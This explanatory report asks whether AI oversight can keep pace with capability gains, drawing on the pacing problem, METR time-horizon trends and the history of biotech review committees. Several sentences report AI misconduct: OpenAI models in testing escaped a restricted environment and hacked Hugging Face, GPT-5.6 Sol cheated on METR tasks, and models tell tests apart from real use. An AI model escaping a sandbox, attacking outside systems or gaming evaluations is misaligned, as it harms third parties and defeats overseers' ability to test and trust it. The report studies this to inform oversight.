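# Whether institutional oversight of advanced AI development can keep pace with capability gains

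## What oversight of AI research involves and why its pace is in doubt

Oversight of advanced AI development is the scrutiny that people outside a development team give to the most capable AI systems and the research that produces them. Company boards, government testing institutes, regulators and international panels all do some of it, but their powers differ greatly. Its pace is in doubt because AI systems improve faster than governments tend to act. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. In a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in late September 2026, Darren Jones, a British MP who worked on technology policy in government,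 similarly said that governments think in years, "not weeks or months".

### What there is to oversee

General-purpose AI is software that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer, whereas older AI did only one. Specialists distinguish the model, which is the trained core, from the system, which is the product built around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the research that produces them, so the models it covers change from year to year.

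Developers train such a model by feeding huge quantities of data through a network of simple connected units. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") when the output is wrong, so nobody specifies the model's behaviour directly. The result is billions or trillions of numbers whose combined effect researchers cannot yet reliably explain, which makes the model hard to inspect. Products in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give a robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

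Overseers therefore rely on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it tends to act. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, and others are red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. Tests that an outside body runs before a model's general release are usually called pre-deployment testing. The results predict real-world behaviour poorly, a weakness that Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. They cite an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. So an overseer can finish a review on time and still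 misjudge the model.

AI agents also make oversight harder. An agent is a model joined to tools (a browser, a memory, a computer it can operate) so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Because an agent takes actions itself, people have less time to step in than they do with a chatbot, whose bad answers usually have no effect until a person acts on them.

### The stages at which an outsider could look

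A frontier model passes through roughly six stages, and an outsider could in principle examine any of them. The first four stages in the table occur before anything is released to the public.

| Stage | What the developer does | What an outsider could examine | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a training run | Chooses data, chips and budget | Planned computing power, data sources, safety plans | None |
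| Training | Builds a base model, then refines it | Interim results, security of the weights | None |
| Internal testing | Checks for useful and dangerous abilities | The model itself, the company's own test results | None |
| Internal deployment | Uses the model inside the company | Permissions, activity logs, incidents | None |
| Release | Offers the model to customers or publishes its weights | The finished model, its safeguards, the decision to release | Begins |
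| Use | Monitors and updates the product | Misuse, failures, effects on society | Continues |

The boundaries between stages are less clear than they look in a table. Initial training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then typically alternate between refining the model and testing it until they are satisfied with the results, so there may be no natural point at which an outside examiner can test a finished model.

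At the planning stage there is no model to test, so an overseer can see only the inputs. Some governance schemes therefore decide which models need stricter treatment by the amount of computing power used in a training run, which a developer can estimate before the run starts. But many recent gains have come from refining models after initial training, or from letting them compute for longer when someone uses them, so a threshold based on training alone is a less reliable guide to a model's ability than it used to be.

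Outsiders know least about the AI systems that companies use internally. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, and policymakers know little about how developers safeguard or evaluate them. A rule that takes effect at release does not cover systems still in internal use. Testing before release can also harm other companies. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The Indian Express describes the legal position in Europe as murky, because the EU's AI Act generally exempts research and tests before release.

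If releasing a model turns out to be a mistake, the developer can restrict or withdraw access if it runs the model on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights it has published. A review that finishes a week after the weights are published may therefore come too late to affect the release.

### The pacing problem

Scholars of law and technology call the wider pattern the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the institutions meant to oversee it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), which grew from a "Pacing Project" at Arizona State University, describes the problem across a group of technologies that includes nanotechnology and biotechnology. The gap can widen as technologies accelerate while legislatures, agencies and courts stay as slow as they were or get slower. This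 leaves some technologies under rules that fit an earlier version of them and others under no rules.

Andrew Askland's introduction to the book uses privacy law to show how law falls behind technology. Legislators write a rule for particular technologies and practices, the practices change, and the rule no longer fits. Thresholds on training compute are a fair AI example. Askland also considers the reply that this gap is inevitable and people should learn to live with it. He rejects it because law works by applying principles to facts, so lawmakers must understand the facts to choose a suitable principle, and judges must understand them to apply it.

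Still, oversight can sometimes lag behind a technology without disaster. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, gives the example of cars. Countries put millions of dirty vehicles on the road before cleaning them up, and the controls did more or less catch up. This was possible because the pollutants were known substances that behaved in known ways, even if the engine was new, and because the environment could bear the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. For late oversight of AI to be safe, its harms would similarly have to arrive gradually and in a form people recognise. That is plausible for some harms, but much less so for those from a dangerous model whose weights are already public.

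### The Collingridge dilemma

Making institutions faster might ease the pacing problem, but it would not remove a difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In his account, people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know what the harms are and are able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't yet know the harms, and by the time they know them, change has become slow and expensive. Evgeny Morozov quotes the short version in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

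Collingridge also used the car as an example. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, engineers in 1908 could easily have altered the car's design, but nobody could have anticipated air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time anyone could foresee these problems, too much else depended on cars as they were. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many, and people with a stake in the existing version organise to defend it. Collingridge called the early difficulty of foreseeing problems the prediction horn of the dilemma, and the later difficulty of changing the technology the control horn.

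Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless and concentrated on the control side of the dilemma. He advised preferring decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy and inexpensive to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), find that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies, which included keeping several technical options alive and favouring many small units over a few very large ones. Frontier AI has developed contrary to both remedies, with a small number of models, each costing hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, now underlying applications in healthcare, finance and education.

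Croy reasonably objects that the remedy depends on the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out, because being able to correct mistakes costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires some estimate of how bad the mistakes will be. Croy's answer is that ignorance is never so complete. The electric car of 1990 was new too, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. This seems right, and it helps with AI, where each generation of models gives partial evidence about the next. But that evidence goes out of date. Because of the pacing problem, an overseer who takes two years to act on what one generation revealed is again almost unable to predict the consequences.

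### Research towards something that does not yet exist

Much frontier research aims at a system with general human-level ability, and there is no agreed example of one. This makes both problems worse. Legislators would have to write rules for something nobody has examined, and its effects are about as hard to predict as they could be.

A new AI system is hard to control even before anyone uses it, because its predecessors are already entrenched. By early 2026 almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI, companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the infrastructure behind it, and governments increasingly saw it as strategically important. In Collingridge's dilemma, overseers know too little about a technology early on and meet strong resistance to controlling it later. With AI, they face both problems at once.

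Parson looks at three more hopeful cases, all scares that arose from scientific research itself: early genetic engineering, altered influenza viruses and particle colliders. In all three, the risks were very poorly understood, but the means of control were strong, because public agencies funded much of the work and could attach conditions or impose a pause, and the researchers formed small, closely connected communities. The risks of frontier AI are also poorly understood, but public agencies mostly can't use funding to control the research, because companies pay for it and can continue without grants.

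Parson places AI in his hardest category, technologies so diffuse and loosely defined that controls tend to be too broad, too narrow or easy to sidestep. He was writing before ChatGPT, when a US funding moratorium on the influenza work was still in force. His description now fits the frontier less well than it fits AI in general, because training runs that need tens of thousands of chips are not diffuse. For hard cases, he recommends adopting controls before the knowledge is firm, designing them so that officials can tighten or loosen them, and giving more authority to technically competent bodies. He concedes that this would be a real shift of power away from elected decision-makers.

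Bengio and colleagues call the same problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Neither they nor Parson can say in general how much evidence is enough to justify acting.

### What "keeping pace" means and how to measure it

People often mean different things when they argue about whether oversight can keep pace. They may mean knowing what the newest models can do, including unreleased ones, or reaching a decision before harm occurs, or updating rules and tests before they become obsolete.

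An oversight body can manage one of these and fail at the others. A government laboratory might get every new model a month before release and test it expertly, but have no authority over the release date. A regulator might have the power to ban a model but not see it until customers have it. A board might review every launch promptly but use a two-year-old checklist and miss whatever it leaves out.

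The rest of this report compares such bodies on four measures. *Set-up time* runs from an official proposal or first formal step to the day a body can use its powers. *Review time* is how long the body takes to examine one model, product or experiment and issue a report or decision. *Revision time* is how long it takes to change its own rules, tests or thresholds. The *power to hold back* is legal or contractual authority to stop training, use or release until a review is complete.

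The time it takes to set up oversight starts when a law is proposed, because the technology keeps changing before the law is adopted. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in early 2021, well before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers had to rework the text to cover general-purpose models before they could adopt it.

The three times mean little without knowing whether the oversight body can hold back a release. If it can, a six-month review makes the developer wait six months, and the delay hurts the company and its customers, who will press for a shorter or narrower review. If it can't, the same review produces a report on a model that people have already been using for months. Short set-up times need the same caution, since a voluntary panel can start work within weeks of being proposed partly because it doesn't have to wait to be granted powers.

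## How fast capabilities grow compared with institutional delays

Whether two years is a long set-up time depends on how much the models change in that time. The usual measure of that change comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI agents can do unaided. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, and tracks how quickly that length doubles. Anyone can easily use the doubling time to estimate how far the frontier moves while an institution drafts a law or examines a model, though it is less clear what the estimate means.

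### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and it starts with people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts new results, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. METR then has an AI agent attempt every task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

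P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when t equals H. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 0.8.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of GPT-4, from early 2023, at about 3.5 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 320 minutes. These figures are how long the tasks take people. When an agent completes a task, it is usually several times faster than a person, and a five-hour horizon does not mean that it can run unattended for five hours.

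### The doubling times

METR's original data showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In its January 2026 revision, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The revised doubling time depends heavily on the starting date: 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so some of the apparent speed-up comes from METR's choice of tasks.

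The 89-day figure is the most dramatic and probably the least reliable. It covers the shortest period, METR published no confidence interval for it, and in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary page that tabulates METR's data file as of October 2026, gives 129 days for the period since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. That figure, a little over four months, seems better for planning.

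The UK government's AI Security Institute has sharply revised its estimate of how fast AI cyber capabilities are growing. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, and in November 2025 the institute gave the same figure for cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system. By February 2026 it had cut the cyber estimate to 4.7 months, using data since late 2024 and an 80% success rate. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat that trend too. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they mark a new, faster trend or a one-off jump. It also applies the 80% standard to METR's software results and finds a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 with Mythos Preview included.

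The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen steadily for years. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five index points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. A gain of 15 points a year, for example, would match three doublings a year, or one every four months.

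METR published two newer measurements in November 2026. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the figure was 1.9 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research itself, with considerable uncertainty.

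Others cannot easily check this evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. The cause matters mainly because it affects whether the faster pace will last.

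*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's newest tests of public models. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

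### What a delay amounts to

If capability doubles every d months, a delay of L months contains L/d doublings. Over the delay, capability therefore grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If a law takes 24 months from proposal to taking effect and the time horizon doubles every seven months, the horizon doubles about 3.4 times in that period, growing to about 11 times its initial length. If it doubles every four months, it doubles six times and grows to 64 times its initial length. During a two-week review, even at the four-month rate, the horizon grows by only about 8%.

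| Trend | Doubling time | Growth over 24 months | Growth over two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 8 times | 4% |
| Software tasks, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 11 times | 5% |
| Cyber tasks, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 34 times | 7% |
| Software tasks, later readings | 4 months | 64 times | 8% |
| Software tasks since 2024, January 2026 fit | 89 days | About 300 times | 12% |

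Small changes in the doubling time greatly change how much the time horizon grows during a two-year delay. METR's "seven months" is rounded from 196 days, which gives growth by a factor of 13 rather than 11. METR's January interval for the trend since 2023, 107 to 161 days, gives a factor between about 23 and 113. If Anthropic's doubled pace carried over to the time horizon, which is a large assumption, a four-month doubling time would become two months and the factor of 64 would become 4,096. These results vary too much to be much use as a forecast, but on every estimate the time horizon grows far more during a two-year delay than during a two-week one.

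The formula is perhaps more useful in reverse, to find how much time an institution has. If it wants to act before the horizon has grown by a factor of k, it has L = d × log₂(k), where d is the doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, an institution that wants to act before the horizon has grown by half has about ten weeks from test to decision, which is less than the 11 weeks METR spent at Anthropic.

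Two weeks is a realistic length for a narrow technical review, since METR says a single time-horizon measurement takes at least one to two weeks. But the 8% is misleading because models improve in jumps. While testing Mythos Preview, the UK AI Security Institute received a newer version, which completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had finished before. An overseer who had just approved the earlier version would have been out of date by much more than 8%.

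This illustration does not measure danger. A model with a horizon 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous. It might become able to do a particular harmful task after a single doubling, in which case the next five would add little to that risk. Or defenders might improve as fast as attackers. The institute's cyberattack simulations use small, undefended networks, and the institute says its evidence does not show how well the same abilities would work against defended ones.

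### How far the measurements support the calculation

The newest models are close to the limit of what current tests can measure. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks behind its published figures through mid-2026. According to Metavert, only five of those 228 tasks take a person that long. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it put at eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Its estimate for the early version of Mythos Preview was about 17 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. The British testers also had trouble measuring the newest models, which got near-perfect scores on their longest tasks. Applying a four-month doubling time to 2027 therefore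 extends the trend past the point where anyone could reliably measure it.

The trend is more robust than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The delay formula uses only the doubling time, so its results should be fairly robust to such errors. METR may also have used stronger people on the harder tasks, a bias the check could not rule out.

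Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of METR's 228 tasks, estimates from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, it hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Models crossed that easy stretch in 2024 and early 2025, which may account for some of the speed-up in the fits that start in 2024. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius do. If he is right, "64 times" describes only the length of tasks, and whether progress looks steady, as on Epoch's index, or explosive, as on METR's chart, depends partly on the choice of units.

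Most people would not trust a model with a job if it succeeds only half the time, and the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Metavert's table lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short. METR finds that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so using the stricter standard lowers the starting point but leaves the growth factor about the same.

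Results on real work are more mixed. Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents thus did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could manage at this modest success rate at least doubled in seven months. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds a horizon of only 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, about 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark projections imply. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those projections did.

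So the growth factor may be well below 64 for dependable work, but may not be for work that succeeds only occasionally. Which factor matters to an overseer depends on the harm. A hospital needs a system that is nearly always right, but an attacker who can easily try again does not. Mythos Preview completed one of the simulated attacks in six of ten attempts, and that failure rate would give a network's owner little protection against repeated attempts.

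### Whether slow adoption gives institutions time

Even if models improve this fast, they might change society more slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and the slow spread of those products through the economy. Products spread slowly because people have to learn new tools and firms have to reorganise around them. Regulation and caution slow adoption further in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI follows the same course, institutions have to keep pace with adoption rather than with capabilities, and they can adapt as they did to earlier technologies.

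The evidence on messy work supports them. Kapoor told reporters that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America, and an agent that can reliably handle only 16 minutes of research won't replace a profession within months. For harms that arise through ordinary use, such as bad medical advice or unfair hiring, slow adoption probably gives regulators more time than the formula implies.

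But the companies that build the models adopt them first, and quickly. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. This adoption doesn't depend on hospitals or schools reorganising. Models can also cause harm before they reach customers, since the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the economy as a whole, but slow adoption there gives overseers no extra time to deal with an agent that escapes from a test.

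Outsiders are also likely to underestimate the pace if they study only released models. According to Metavert, METR judged in a report on early 2026 that companies' internal models probably had 50% horizons of at least 16 hours, when the best public models had horizons of about 12. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI), the blogger Zvi grants that a single jump with an otherwise unchanged growth rate could explain the public models' results, but argues that this explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Overseers therefore need access to internal models to know which doubling time to use, and Mother Jones reports that companies still decide whether to give organisations like METR that access.

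## Committees that reviewed genetic engineering and dangerous pathogen research

Overseers of genetic engineering had an easier start than those of frontier AI, because leading researchers asked for scrutiny of their own work and paused some of it while they assessed the hazards. A later US scheme for research on dangerous pathogens, like the oversight of genetic engineering, used federal funding to control what scientists did, but it worked much less well.

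### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg convened seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), an open letter published in the journal Science on 26 July, asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the dangers. According to Time's *Doomsday*, one kind involved animal tumour viruses and the other increased drug resistance or toxicity in bacteria. The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, pioneers of the technique, so the pause would also restrict some of the people who asked for it.

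Many scientists protested the pause, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everyone observed it.

The conference the letter called for met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975, seven months after the letter appeared. The National Library of Medicine counts 150 scientists and Time counts 134, and lawyers also took part. The participants worked out how to classify experiments by risk, which precautions each class needed, and which experiments should stay on hold until scientists knew more. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published that June, Berg and four fellow organisers noted that the technique had no practical application yet, though they fully expected it to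 have some. The pause therefore delayed research without taking a product away from anyone.

### Guidelines and local committees

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974. The committee's first big job was to draft rules, and it relied heavily on the Asilomar conclusions. NIH published the first guidelines in 1976, according to *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014), part of a review by the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government on health. That was about two years after the open letter, and in the meantime the committee was helping to set conditions for grants.

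Some officials wanted formal regulations, but NIH made the guidelines a condition of its funding instead. An institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow them in all such research, including projects NIH did not fund. A company that took no NIH money could legally ignore them.

The guidelines matched the precautions to the risk of the experiment. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, traces their two forms of containment to the 1975 meeting. Physical containment uses barriers such as restricted rooms and sealed cabinets, and biological containment uses organisms that are unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

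Each institution also had to create its own review committee, now called an institutional biosafety committee, to judge the risks of planned work and certify that the safety measures were adequate. This spread review across many institutions and kept it close to the laboratories, but it also meant that institutions judged their own researchers. They do have to report problems to a higher authority. NIH (2026), which compares the agency's current and proposed rules, lists a 30-day deadline for reporting significant problems or accidents. Institutions must immediately report any potential exposure in a laboratory at the two highest biosafety levels, which are for work with the most dangerous microbes.

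NIH loosened the rules as evidence about the risks came in. It introduced a faster review process in 1993, and in a 1996 notice it said it had "continuously relinquished oversight" of parts of the field as they matured. But researchers at NIH-funded institutions still need the NIH director's approval before they deliberately transfer drug resistance to bacteria, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Berg's group had singled out drug-resistance experiments of this kind in 1974.

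Congress held hearings in the 1970s and early 1980s. Members proposed bills to turn the guidelines into regulations, extend them to privately funded research and give a national commission some of NIH's role, but none became law. The limits of the arrangement were visible by 1980, when an American investigator was found to have carried out the first gene transfer experiment on patients, going to Italy and Israel to avoid the committee. The investigator lost access to NIH funding, which was a serious penalty for an academic scientist but came after the experiment.

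### Gene therapy and the committee's decline

The committee was better prepared for gene therapy, in which doctors transfer genes into a patient's cells to treat disease. A presidential commission reported on human genetic engineering in 1982, and NIH created a gene therapy subcommittee in 1984. A year later the subcommittee drafted guidance with more than 100 scientific and ethical questions that researchers would have to answer. This was all done well before anyone submitted a human trial for review. The committee approved its first trial in 1988, after a delay because the investigators were reluctant to share safety data they hoped to publish.

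The committee's review of gene therapy is a rare case of an oversight body getting ahead of a technology. Gene therapy developed slowly, which helped. The committee wrote its questions three years before it approved a trial, and they were still relevant when the trial arrived.

In the early 1990s the number of proposals grew quickly, and many closely resembled earlier ones. The committee still reviewed all of them, as did the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, and local ethics and biosafety committees. In 1995 NIH and the FDA agreed that the FDA would take main responsibility and that NIH would publicly review only novel trials. NIH proposed abolishing the committee in 1996. After public resistance, it kept the committee but removed its role in approving trials.

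In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial. Investigators found failures in the reporting of serious adverse events, in the FDA's sharing of information with NIH and the committee, and in the handling of researchers' conflicts of interest. Many researchers had been sending required reports of adverse events to the FDA but not to NIH. The committee had already lost its veto over trial plans, but keeping it would not have fixed the reporting of what happened after a trial began.

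In 2000, NIH quickly moved the committee's public reviews ahead of the local ones so that local reviewers could use the committee's advice. But a shared NIH and FDA database, which gave the public information about trials and investigators one place to report adverse events, did not start operating until 2004.

By 2013, the committee's members first screened each proposal, and the investigator heard within 15 days whether the committee wanted a public review. If it did, the investigator presented the trial and answered questions at one of its quarterly meetings. The committee reviewed every proposal publicly in 1992, but only 37% in 2002 and 20% in 2012. Investigators did not have to follow the committee's recommendations, but they could not enrol patients until the local committees approved the trial, and those local committees often relied on its advice.

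The Institute of Medicine concluded in December 2013 that most of NIH's individual reviews of gene transfer protocols no longer added anything to the other checks and might be slowing research (Medical Xpress, *New IOM report assesses oversight of clinical gene transfer protocols*, 2013). It also suggested that NIH consider a similar process for trials using other emerging technologies. NIH ended case-by-case review in 2019, more than five years later.

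The two-stage process seems the most useful part of this history for AI. The first review takes up to 15 days, about as long as METR's narrow technical tests, and lets reviewers save slower, public scrutiny for whatever is new. But the process works only if reviewers can tell from a proposal which projects are new in a way that matters. A gene therapy proposal described the gene, the delivery method and the patients, while a plan for training an AI model gives reviewers much less information about what the model will be able to do.

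### The pause on pathogen experiments

The next big dispute was about gain-of-function research, which gives microbes new or stronger properties. In 2012, scientists published two experiments showing how to alter a dangerous bird flu virus so it could spread between mammals. Two accidents at federal laboratories in mid-2014 added to the alarm. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing they were dead, and FDA researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room.

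That autumn, the US government paused funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH identified 21 affected projects. Unlike the 1974 pause, this one came from the government and was enforced through funding. It also lasted far longer, because officials took until 2017 to decide what should replace it.

The replacement was a review framework from the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department. An agency such as NIH first decided whether a proposal was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. If so, it referred the proposal to a group of experts from across the department. The group weighed the risks and benefits, checked whether a safer method could answer the same question, and sent the agency a nonbinding recommendation.

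By September 2022, after nearly five years, the group had reviewed three proposals. Two were flu projects that NIH first funded in 2013 and the pause stopped in 2014. The group reviewed them in 2018 and allowed them to continue, after a wait of about four years. It found the third acceptable with extra precautions, and NIH funded that project after a revision removed the enhanced pathogens altogether, which may be the framework's only visible effect on an experiment.

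The pause had affected 21 projects but the framework led to only three reviews, so either the new definition was much narrower or agencies were not referring everything they should have. GAO found that the department could not be sure it was receiving every proposal it should review, because it had never defined "reasonably anticipated". The framework also excluded naturally occurring pathogens, surveillance and vaccine development.

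Review depended on researchers predicting what they would create, so some experiments escaped it because nobody predicted the result. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know describes an experiment linked to the Wuhan Institute of Virology that produced a SARS-like virus with 10,000 times its initial viral load. NIH said the experiment had not gone through the proper oversight because the result was unexpected. NIH later asked the institute for its complete laboratory notes but did not get them.

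Privately funded research could escape the framework too. U.S. Right to Know says that such work on potential pandemic pathogens is unregulated unless it involves a "select agent", a pathogen or toxin on a federal list. One privately funded laboratory voluntarily told the CDC that it planned to combine the original SARS virus with the virus that causes COVID-19. The government would not otherwise have known about the project. The list can also be slow to cover new pathogens. Officials told GAO that adding a newly emerged virus such as SARS-CoV-2 would burden the clinics and laboratories responding to the outbreak, and the law lets the department waive the list's requirements for at most 60 days in a public health emergency.

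### The replacements of 2024 to 2026

The government announced a broader policy in 2024, but a new administration ordered a replacement in May 2025. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists notices from May and June 2025 about suspending or terminating dangerous experiments. The new rules took much longer. The order's deadlines had passed without a policy by September, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine. It also reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research.

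The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on 20 July, about 14 months after the order. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by the potential for serious harm to society and by seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment. An independent body must review any project that might produce such an outcome before an agency can fund it. The policy gave agencies 90 days to create that body. Each review should take no more than 90 days where practicable, and an expedited one no more than 30.

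Some provisions address faults in the 2017 framework. A project has the "potential" to produce a dangerous result if relevant experts would expect that result with a "non-trivial likelihood". This definition is still vague, but it is more than the earlier framework offered. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that the rules did not apply to them. If an experiment unexpectedly starts to look like prohibited research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

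The suspension of potentially dangerous work stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the reviews, so a late committee delays the research but leaves the public no less protected. AI development, by contrast, usually continues while governments decide how to review it.

That default has drawbacks. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports infectious disease experts' concern that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Some evidence supports them, since GAO says that research that enhances pathogens has contributed to influenza vaccines.

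NIH is replacing the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. It announced the effort in September 2025 and published a draft in August 2026. Public comment closed that October. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to cover all biohazards while reducing the paperwork for low-risk research.

The table puts these schemes on the report's four measures. The review times in the first column are for gene therapy trials.

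| Measure | Recombinant DNA committee | 2017 pathogen framework | 2026 pathogen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up time | About 2 years from the open letter to the guidelines | About 3 years from the funding pause | About 14 months from order to policy, plus 90 days allowed for creating the review body |
| Review time | 15 days for a first look, then a quarterly meeting for selected trials | Two projects paused in 2014 got their review in 2018 | 90 days, or 30 if expedited |
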